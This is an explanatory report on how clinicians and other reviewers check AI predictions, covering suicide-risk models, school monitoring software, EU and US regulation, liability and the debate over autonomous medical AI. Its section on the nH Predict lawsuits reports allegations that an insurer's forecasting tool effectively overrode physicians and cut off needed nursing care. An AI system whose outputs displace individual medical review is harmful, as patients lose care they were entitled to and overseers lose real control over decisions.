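In *Prediction of Suicide Attempts Using Clinician Assessment*, Nock, Millner and colleagues (2022) tested combinations of three sources of prediction among 1,818 psychiatric patients in a Boston emergency department. The clinician responsible for each patient estimated the chance of a suicide attempt, the patient answered a questionnaire on a tablet, and a model calculated a score from the patient's earlier medical records. After adjustment for patients lost to follow-up, about 13% attempted suicide within a month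 and 22% within six months.

| Information used | AUROC at one month | AUROC at six months |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Medical records | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Clinician and records | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Patient's questionnaire | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Questionnaire and records | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| All three | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The clinician's forecast seems to have added some predictive value to the records, at least over one month, but it added almost nothing once the patient's own answers were available. These differences are uncertain because each AUROC has a standard error of 0.03 to 0.05. Combined with the records, 20 questions predicted attempts within a month as well as the full questionnaire did.

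The clinicians' task was also harder than it appears from the table, because they estimated the chance of an attempt if the patient went untreated, while the researchers counted attempts among patients who may well have received treatment.

Software combined the three sources in this study, and no clinician saw the model's score. Clinicians who combine a score with their own judgement may do worse, as the radiologists did with chest X-rays. A service could instead ask the clinician for a separate estimate and let software combine it with the score. The clinician would still decide on care.

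#### When a flagged patient denies suicidal thoughts

Clinicians often respond to a suicide flag by asking the patient about suicidal thoughts. *Combining Machine Learning Models and Screening to Enhance Suicide Risk Identification* (Goklish, Haroz and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of how much a "no" should reassure the clinician. The study covered 26,896 adult visits to an emergency department of the Indian Health Service, the US agency that provides healthcare to American Indians and Alaska Natives. At each visit, staff used a short screening questionnaire that asks about wishing to be dead, thoughts of suicide and past attempts. A suicide attempt or death followed within 90 days of 102 visits.

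The researchers calculated afterwards what would have happened if staff had relied on the questionnaire, on a model that used medical records, or on both. The numbers of flagged visits are approximations derived from the published accuracy figures.

| Who counts as at risk | Visits flagged | Share of cases found | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive questionnaire | 820 | 18% | 2.2% |
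| Top 5% of model scores | 1,250 | 43% | 3.5% |
| Either of these | 1,800 | 48% | 2.7% |
| Both of these | 250 | 13% | 5.0% |
| Top 25% of model scores | 6,750 | 78% | 1.2% |
| Top 25% or positive questionnaire | 7,000 | 80% | 1.2% |

The model's top 5% of scores included about 44 of the 102 cases. If reviewers had dismissed every flagged patient with a negative questionnaire, they would have kept only about 13 of those 44. The share of flags that were correct would have risen from 3.5% to 5.0%, so the reviewers would have seemed to improve the system while discarding most of its correct flags.

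A negative answer to a suicide screening question is a poor reason by itself to override a model's suicide-risk flag, because some patients conceal suicidal thoughts and others become suicidal only after the visit. None of the patients who died by suicide had screened positive in the 90 days before their death.

The exact figures may not apply elsewhere. The 102 visits involved only 55 patients, and nobody has validated the questionnaire for American Indian and Alaska Native people. Staff may also have asked the questions hurriedly or without privacy. The model had an advantage because its inputs included past screening results and recorded suicidal thoughts.

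Goklish and colleagues prefer to keep screening everyone and use the model as a safety net. A high score would prompt staff to reassess someone who had screened negative, or to screen someone they had missed. In all, 37% of visits to the department had no recorded screening. The questionnaire remains essential for new patients, because the model has little data on people with no medical history there.

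### Programmes and trials that count suicide attempts

#### REACH VET

The US Department of Veterans Affairs runs REACH VET, the best-known programme that acts on suicide predictions. Every month, a model identifies the patients at each medical centre with the highest predicted risk, about one in a thousand. A coordinator gives their names to their clinicians, who reconsider each patient's treatment and contact the patient to offer more support. The clinicians do not have to decide whether the score is correct before they act.

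The department's before-and-after evaluation, published in 2021, linked the programme to more outpatient appointments, more safety plans and fewer recorded suicide attempts. It did not show a fall in deaths by suicide. The evaluation is more encouraging than the evidence from Birmingham or Vanderbilt because it measured what happened to patients. But it was not randomised, and because it measured the programme as a whole, it cannot show whether the clinicians' review added anything to the model's selection of patients and the offer of help.

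#### Testing flags in three health systems

A randomised trial in three US health systems should provide stronger evidence. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* (Stumbo, Hooker and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for behavioural health clinics at Kaiser Permanente Northwest, Henry Ford Health and HealthPartners. In a stepped-wedge trial, every clinic eventually adopts the new system, in random order, and clinics still waiting serve as a comparison for those that have started.

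The main outcome is the number of fatal and non-fatal suicide attempts within 90 and 180 days of a visit. The researchers expected enrolment to end in July 2025, so the 180-day follow-up would end in early 2026.

The trial also tests a response to patients who deny suicidal thoughts. In usual care, assessment may stop when a patient skips the screening question or answers "no". In the new system, a flag prompts the clinician to continue to a full risk assessment, as if the patient had answered "yes". The new system's success will still depend partly on what the patient is willing to disclose. After the assessment, the clinician decides on care without a recommendation from the model. Stumbo and colleagues chose this design partly because patients and clinicians had feared that predictions would lead to coercive treatment.

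Even this trial will need careful interpretation, because clinicians who ask more patients about suicide may learn of attempts that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. The recorded rate of attempts could then stay the same or rise even if the true rate fell.

#### Showing the score to emergency clinicians

Another trial isolates the effect of showing clinicians the risk score. According to its listing on Syfrah, a website that tracks clinical trials, researchers plan to enrol 4,000 patients who come to an emergency department with a psychiatric concern. They will randomly choose which patients' clinicians receive the score and count suicide attempts over the following six months. They will also examine whether any benefit comes from changes in the clinicians' decisions.

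Because these patients are at high risk, a trial of feasible size could give a useful answer. If 22% of patients attempt suicide within six months, as in the Boston study, a trial with 2,000 patients in each group would have about an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 18.5%. The neurology trial would have needed more than six times as many patients to detect a halving of risk.

### Student monitoring outside health services

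Outside health services, people with no clinical relationship to the person concerned also review suicide flags. The International Association for Suicide Prevention's page *Artificial Intelligence and Suicide Prevention* notes that many people now turn to chatbots during a suicidal crisis, so technology companies must also decide how to respond. Schools in the United States have faced a similar problem for years with software that monitors students' accounts.

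Gaggle, one of the best-known products, scans documents, emails and other material in students' school accounts for signs of self-harm, violence, bullying and other dangers. The company's staff review the flagged material and decide whether to alert the school. In an emergency they call a school official, and if nobody answers they may ask the police to check on the student.

These reviewers can read the flagged words and reject obvious mistakes, such as a quotation from a novel. But they cannot see the student's medical record or interview the student, so they may not know that a frightening paragraph is an assignment or that the student already sees a counsellor. They can pass the flag on or dismiss it, but they cannot offer care.

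In August 2025 the Associated Press reported on about 1,200 incidents that Gaggle had flagged to the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, over ten months. School officials judged almost two thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 false alarms caused by homework. These figures cover every kind of concern, not only self-harm, and do not count students in danger whom the software never flagged.

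School staff can do more than the company's reviewers because they can talk to the student and may know the family, but they can also do more harm. The Associated Press reported that nearly 500 Gaggle alerts in Polk County, Florida, over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, or about one for every seven alerts. Some of those students may have been in serious danger, but the figures do not show how many needed to be in hospital. An alert based on a few sentences from a school account should lead first to a private conversation with someone trained to assess suicide risk. A school needs to know before it buys such software who will hold that conversation when an alert arrives at night or during the holidays.

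## Who is responsible for review, and whether it should be required

The nurse, neurologist or school official who makes the final decision about a prediction may also take the blame if someone is harmed. Laws in the European Union and the United States now rely on such reviewers, but differ in what they require of the hospitals and companies involved.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The main duties in the EU AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. These include most AI software that diagnoses patients or guides their treatment, because EU law treats such software as a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale.

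Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the manufacturer to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 applies to the organisation that uses the system. A hospital must give oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and support them in the task (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026, *The EU AI Act*). The hospital must also follow the manufacturer's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

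Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A hospital could appoint trained reviewers with full authority and still find that they accept most wrong predictions. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard. Physicians with 20 hours of training in AI still did worse when researchers planted errors in the AI's advice.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties for medical devices to 2 August 2028. For systems that are high-risk because of their purpose, such as those that triage emergency patients, the duties apply from 2 December 2027. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), so compliance guides that give August 2026 as the deadline are out of date. Hospitals may need the extra time. Dennstädt and colleagues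 cite a survey in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready.

A manufacturer that lawfully sold one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The Act as passed in 2024 set a final deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, so a public hospital should check which rule applies to its systems.

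These duties could also be reduced before they take effect. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of medical device law that would exempt AI devices from the high-risk requirements, though the Commission could reintroduce some later, as the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) explains. When members of the European Parliament considered a similar change for the amending law, a campaign group objected in Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose the obligations that give the label meaning. The final amending law kept medical devices under the full requirements. The December proposal is still pending, and Taylor Wessing expects the main decision to be made on that proposal, according to *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026).

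### The US exemption for software that clinicians can check

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, the US Congress exempted some decision software from regulation as a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) reviews the four conditions the software must meet. It must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, and must support a health professional. The fourth condition, quoted in Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, is that the software is intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations rather than rely primarily on them.

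This last condition concerns what the manufacturer intends. The manufacturer does not have to show that clinicians review the basis, or that they catch errors when they do. Yet an exempt product can reach a hospital without the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checking its accuracy, which leaves the clinician as one of the main safeguards.

The FDA used to treat risk scores as outside the exemption. An FDA chart of its 2022 policy lists risk scores, probabilities of disease and time-critical outputs as signs that software is a device. In January 2026 the agency replaced that policy with a revised *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). According to McDermott's *FDA loosens the reins*, the new guidance drops the language on risk scores and includes one among its examples of software the agency does not intend to regulate. The FDA's commissioner said the aim was to cut unnecessary regulation.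 Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the agency did not ask for public comment, which is unusual for a revision of this size.

Software that predicts future cardiovascular risk from established data such as blood pressure and smoking can qualify for the exemption, but it becomes a regulated device if it predicts imminent events or adds unvalidated inputs, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*. Software that detects sepsis from real-time data does not qualify, according to Docnotes' *Clinical decision support* (2026). Software that forecasts a psychiatric crisis within 28 days falls somewhere between these examples, so a hospital that buys it should ask the manufacturer to state in writing whether it considers the product a device, and why.

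#### Can a clinician review the basis of a risk score?

Whether a clinician can review the basis for a prediction depends on what counts as the basis. A doctor who uses the Framingham score can look up the published equation, enter the patient's cholesterol and blood pressure, and get the same result. A nurse using the Birmingham crisis model could check some of its inputs against the record, but could not reproduce the calculation. She could still read a plain description of the method, the patients in the training data and the model's accuracy. The FDA asked for descriptions of roughly this kind in its 2022 chart.

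If the basis means the inputs, the method and the test results, a manufacturer can meet the condition for most risk scores. A clinician could then reject a score because an input is wrong or the model is unsuitable for the patient, but she still couldn't judge whether 20% is the right figure for that patient. Barreñada and colleagues' models performed well overall but gave very different estimates for the same patient, and inspecting one model's inputs would not have revealed those differences.

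The exemption therefore makes more sense for a recommendation that a clinician can compare with a guideline, such as a drug for high blood pressure, than for a forecast. A clinician can review what went into a forecast but can't independently verify the result. The group-level audit described earlier is especially important for an exempt risk score, because the score may not have been tested any other way.

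### Liability when a reviewed prediction is wrong

A patient who sues for negligence generally has to show that a clinician fell below the standard of a reasonable colleague and that this caused harm. Neither following a model nor overriding it settles by itself whether the clinician met that standard. Courts have decided few cases of either kind, so it is hard to predict how much weight a judge would give to a dismissed alert in the record. A hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence, and it may also be at fault if it chose an unsuitable model or gave reviewers too little time.

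The manufacturer's liability varies more between jurisdictions. A new EU product liability directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product and covers medically recognised psychological harm. American courts have been less consistent about whether software is a product. In many US states, a company that makes a drug or device can meet its duty to warn by warning the physician instead of the patient. An instruction to "review every output" may therefore protect the company and expose the clinician to liability, even if the company has good reason to expect reviewers to miss many errors.

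### What a reviewer needs for responsibility to be fair

It is unfair to blame reviewers for mistakes that the job gave them no real chance to avoid. To have that chance, they need at least the following:

| A reviewer needs | A sign that it is missing |
|---|---|
| Time to check | The number of alerts multiplied by the minutes per check comes to more than the hours on the rota |
| Information | The screen shows a score without its main inputs, their dates or the share of past flags that were right |
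| Authority to refuse | Accepting takes one click, but an override needs a manager's approval |
| Protection when refusing | Managers set targets for agreement with the model, or treat every dismissed flag that precedes an event as misconduct |

If a team has time to check only a fifth of its alerts, the hospital has in effect decided to leave the rest unchecked and should be accountable for that decision.

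Reviewers need protection because even a good reviewer will dismiss some flags that turn out to be right. In the earlier audit example, the reviewer chose well but still dismissed flags for 52 patients who would have had a crisis. If managers investigated each of those cases as an error, the reviewer would soon learn to accept every flag. Investigators should ask whether the decision was reasonable given the information available at the time.

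### Insurers' predictions of how long patients need care

If the allegations in lawsuits against two American insurers are true, reviewers lacked real authority and protection. Both cases concern nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. Its developer, naviHealth, belongs to UnitedHealth Group. The insurers sell Medicare Advantage plans, private plans that the US government pays to cover people over 65 or disabled.

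The families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that the tool overrode physicians and led the company to stop paying for nursing care that patients still needed. According to Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, the complaint also alleges that the company disciplined and fired employees who departed from the tool's projections. The complaint relies on an investigation by the news site STAT. STAT reported that managers set clinical employees a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*.

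One percent of a projected 20-day stay is about five hours. If the goal applied to each patient, a reviewer could hardly depart from the forecast. If it applied to the average across patients, a reviewer could extend one stay only by shortening others. Either way, the forecast would limit how long patients could stay. The typical stay for similar patients is also a poor guide to what one patient needs, because some of those patients will have needed much longer.

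UnitedHealth denies the central claim. A spokesperson for Optum, the division that includes naviHealth, said in the Becker's article *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* that qualified physicians decide whether care is medically necessary and that the tool only helps plan recovery.

The second lawsuit, against Humana, makes similar allegations. The *Memorandum Opinion Order* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky summarises the plaintiffs' claim that Humana directed its medical reviewers to end coverage early without considering individual needs. Humana responds in the *Rule 26(f) Report* (2025) that the suit rests on a false premise and that it did not use nH Predict for at least one of the named plaintiffs.

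#### What is established and what is alleged

*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) cites a Senate subcommittee's report on UnitedHealth's denial rates but does not resolve the main factual dispute.

| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict | Finding of a Senate subcommittee's majority staff in 2024 |
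| Managers set a goal of staying within 1% of projected days | STAT's reporting from internal documents; no court finding |
| UnitedHealth punished employees who departed from the projections | Allegation |
| nH Predict makes coverage decisions | Disputed; the court has left the question for later |
| Humana used the tool in place of individual medical review | Allegation, which Humana disputes |

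The higher denial rate shows that something changed, but not that the tool caused the change or that the extra denials were wrong.

The appeal success rate in the Humana case also needs careful interpretation. The plaintiffs allege that 90% of appeals against the denials succeeded, but that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, according to JD Supra's *AI Litigation Insights*. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Patients with the strongest cases are probably the most likely to appeal, so the other 9,980 denials could be mostly right or mostly wrong. A success rate on appeal therefore cannot establish an overall error rate, such as the "90% error rate" that a social media post gave UnitedHealth's AI (discussed in Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*).

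No court has yet ruled on whether either insurer acted wrongly. In the UnitedHealth case, the judge dismissed several claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The company had told members in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, so the plaintiffs can argue that using AI instead broke that promise. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the tool's purpose, the pay and evaluation of the staff who recommend care, and the work of its internal AI review board. The company did not have to disclose the tool's source code.

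As of May 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota expected the case to be ready for trial in December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). In September the court asked both sides to propose further extensions. The Humana case had not reached a decision on class certification by July 2026. In October, Pifer Parduhn reported that the Texas attorney general had opened a separate investigation into UnitedHealth's care denials (*Texas attorney general investigates UnitedHealth over care denials*, 2026). The investigation has produced no finding.

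Federal rules already require Medicare Advantage insurers to consider each patient's circumstances and to have a health professional review any denial made on medical grounds. In 2024 the Medicare agency added that insurers may not end post-hospital care based only on a predicted length of stay. An insurer can easily appear to comply with such a rule because a physician's name is on the decision. To know whether the review was real, a regulator would need the kind of evidence the Minnesota plaintiffs have now obtained, such as staff targets and evaluations. It would also need a record of how often reviewers departed from the forecast.

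### An experiment on dividing responsibility

If reviewers become careless when they share responsibility with a machine, a hospital might get better decisions by making the clinician fully responsible. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested this with 96 licensed physicians in China. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, giving a first answer, then seeing GPT-5.2's advice and having the chance to revise that answer.

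The researchers randomly assigned 24 physicians to each of four groups. A control group read no special statement about responsibility. A second group read that the physician was fully responsible, and a third read that the physician and the AI developer shared responsibility equally. Physicians in the fourth, "dynamic" group saw reminders of responsibility when they disagreed with the AI.

| Responsibility | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
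|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Shared equally | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Dynamic | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Full responsibility made almost no difference to accuracy compared with the control group, although the groups were so small that the true effect could be anything from a loss of 9 percentage points to a gain of 10. Equal sharing appeared to lower accuracy, but that difference may be due to chance. The dynamic group did significantly better than every other group.

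The dynamic result is promising because a reminder at the moment of disagreement is easy to add. But the reminder may have worked just by prompting physicians to look again, whoever was responsible. There are also reasons to doubt the size of the effect. Physicians in the equal and dynamic groups revised their answers at about the same rate, yet their final accuracy differed by 22 points. The average gap between confidence and accuracy, 0.040, is also hard to explain if the researchers measured it separately for each physician. Over only ten cases, even a physician with perfectly judged confidence would show a gap of about 0.1 by chance.

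No participant in the experiment faced a lawsuit or a harmed patient, so it tested the effect of a statement about responsibility, not of liability itself. It does not support the idea that a hospital can make review safer just by declaring the clinician responsible. A service that wanted to use the dynamic design for a crisis forecast would first have to ask for the clinician's own estimate, because otherwise the software could not detect when that estimate differs from the forecast.

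### The dispute over requiring review

In August 2026, JAMA, the journal of the American Medical Association (AMA), published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, the researcher Abe Baker-Butler, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, and Neal Khosla, who runs the health company Curai. They argue that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, adding a physician to correct its errors is likely to make care worse. They expect AI to be ready to work alone in some, maybe many, clinical workflows by 2030.

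The argument has the same form as the break-even condition above. The lung pathologists are a clear example, because their review made the results less accurate than the model's own.

#### The evidence for AI alone

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) sets out the main studies that Emanuel and colleagues cite.

- In 159 simulated consultations, physicians who judged the results rated Google's AMIE system above human physicians at taking a history. For drawing out the patient's complaint, 97% of its ratings were favourable, against 50% for the physicians.
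- OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases. Twenty internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302.
- A Microsoft system diagnosed 56 difficult cases correctly about four times as often as physicians did, at 19.1% lower cost. The physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet.
- In a randomised trial with real patients, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.
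- A 2024 analysis pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. Adding AI helped when people were better than the AI to begin with, but adding a person lowered performance when the AI was better.

The last item matters most for review because the others only compare AI with physicians. Emanuel and colleagues attribute the loss partly to people's tendency to distrust and override algorithms, a tendency found in about three quarters of studies on the subject.

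They acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases. In a simulation, someone has already written down the relevant facts or scripted the patient's answers, whereas a real patient may hide a symptom or not return for a test. On the other hand, AI has improved quickly since these studies, so the results probably understate how well current models would do on simulated cases.

Two of the paper's authors, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, would gain financially if health systems accepted its argument. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai, OpenAI and other AI companies. Their financial interest is a reason to check how they selected their evidence, but it does not refute the pooled experiments or the lung study, which other researchers carried out.

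Studies during real procedures have been less favourable to AI alone. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, describe a study in which experienced doctors were more accurate than the software at classifying polyps during colonoscopies (75.2% against 71.6%). When doctor and software agreed, accuracy was 78.1%. This is consistent with Emanuel and colleagues' argument, which applies only where AI is better alone, but it shows that a hospital has to test whether that is true of the particular task and product.

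#### The replies

John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, replied that physicians "have to be in the loop" and that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine, according to Advisory Board's *AI and physicians*. An AMA framework released the same month lists human connection, judgement and accountability among physicians' lasting responsibilities. The AMA represents physicians, so it too has an interest in the outcome.

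Whyte is right that care involves more than diagnosis, but this does not refute the narrower claim that a physician's veto can make a diagnosis less accurate. A hospital could let AI make the diagnosis and leave the conversation with the patient and the choice of treatment to the physician.

In the same article, Jolene Ackerson, a former physician assistant, recalls intensive care patients who worried her even though their scans and scores were stable. She acted on instinct, and each time the outcome would have been different if she had relied on the data. Her examples show that clinicians can notice things missing from the data, but not how often such instincts are wrong, because people tend to remember the ones that were right. Ackerson works for Optum, whose subsidiary developed nH Predict.

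Her stronger point is that someone must be responsible for the outcome when an algorithm makes a confident but wrong prediction. But a hospital or manufacturer could accept legal responsibility for the errors of a system that works alone, as employers do for their staff, so this doesn't require a clinician to approve each case. Patients might be better off with a hospital that has clearly accepted responsibility than with a hurried reviewer who could not have caught the error.

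*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an article in BMJ Digital Health & AI, accepts that AI alone can outperform people who use it on complex reasoning tasks. But it notes that many participants in those studies had never used advanced generative AI, and it calls for studies with patients in live clinical settings. Practice might improve how physicians use AI, though nobody has shown that it would enable them to match AI alone.

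A rule could also require review of only some cases. Suppose an AI system makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases. If reviewers checked every case and performed like the lung pathologists, they would correct about 4 errors and introduce about 66. If software sent them only the 50 most doubtful cases, and the AI was wrong on 10 of them, they would correct about 2 errors and introduce about 3. Selecting cases this way would avoid nearly all the net harm, but reviewers would have to do better than those pathologists to reduce errors overall.

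#### Forecasts and mental health

The case for using AI alone is weaker for forecasts, because the AI must be clearly better than the clinician and the two often have different information. In the Toronto hospital study, the model and the clinicians identified different patients, so together they found more of the seriously ill than either did alone. The suicide models at Mass General Brigham beat clinicians' ratings, but the models depended on interviews that clinicians conducted.

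It is also harder to establish that AI is better at forecasting in mental health. A written diagnostic case has a reference answer that experts have agreed on, but a suicide forecast can only be checked against the outcome, which the record may miss or care may have prevented. None of the simulated comparisons in the JAMA article shows whether AI or clinicians are better at forecasting a psychiatric crisis.

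A forecast affects a patient only through the action it leads to. A diagnosis of pneumonia points to a treatment, but a 14% chance of a crisis could justify a telephone call, a visit or no change. The choice depends on what the patient wants, what help is available and how much harm a false alarm would do. A service can reasonably let software trigger an offer of help without anyone first approving the score. But only a person who has assessed the patient, and has good grounds apart from the score, should decide to detain them, discharge them or refuse them care.

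EU data protection law generally gives people a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A clinic whose reviewers nearly always accept a risk score could face the same argument.

None of this means that clinicians currently review mental health predictions well. Clinicians who dismiss suicide flags because the patient denies suicidal thoughts may discard most of the correct flags, as the emergency department data showed. A service that requires review still has to measure whether the review helps.

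### Loosening review in stages

In its acne pilot, Utah is trying to move from full review towards AI that works alone. Nolla Health's system can issue new prescriptions without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. Becker's Hospital Review reported in October 2026 that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

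Each stage can rule out only error rates above a certain level. If reviewers find no serious errors among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 500 patients with no serious errors, that upper limit falls to about 0.6%. These figures assume reviewers notice every serious error. If they catch half, the limits double to about 6% and 1.2%.

Physicians who check only a weekly sample of prescriptions find rare errors slowly. Suppose one prescription in 200 is seriously wrong and physicians check 20 a week. They would have about a 10% chance of seeing an error each week, and would take ten or eleven weeks on average to find the first. If the service issued 500 prescriptions a week, about 26 patients would have received a wrong one by then. That delay may be acceptable for a skin cream that a patient can stop using, but not for a drug such as lithium, because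 a wrong dose can be dangerous. Doctronic's pilot, which also loosens review in stages, already includes renewals of drugs for depression, so reviewers in its later stages should look closely for patients whose mood has worsened since the last prescription.

Under a staged plan, the state and the company should also agree in advance how many errors would restore full review. A major software update should restart the patient count, because the results from the first 500 patients apply to the earlier version.

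Mental health services could not copy this plan for a crisis model, because reviewers cannot tell whether an individual forecast is wrong. A service could instead loosen its review of how staff respond to forecasts. A nurse might first approve every follow-up call to a flagged patient. If patients welcomed the calls and few complained, the service could book them automatically and have staff check a weekly sample of patients, including some who were not flagged.
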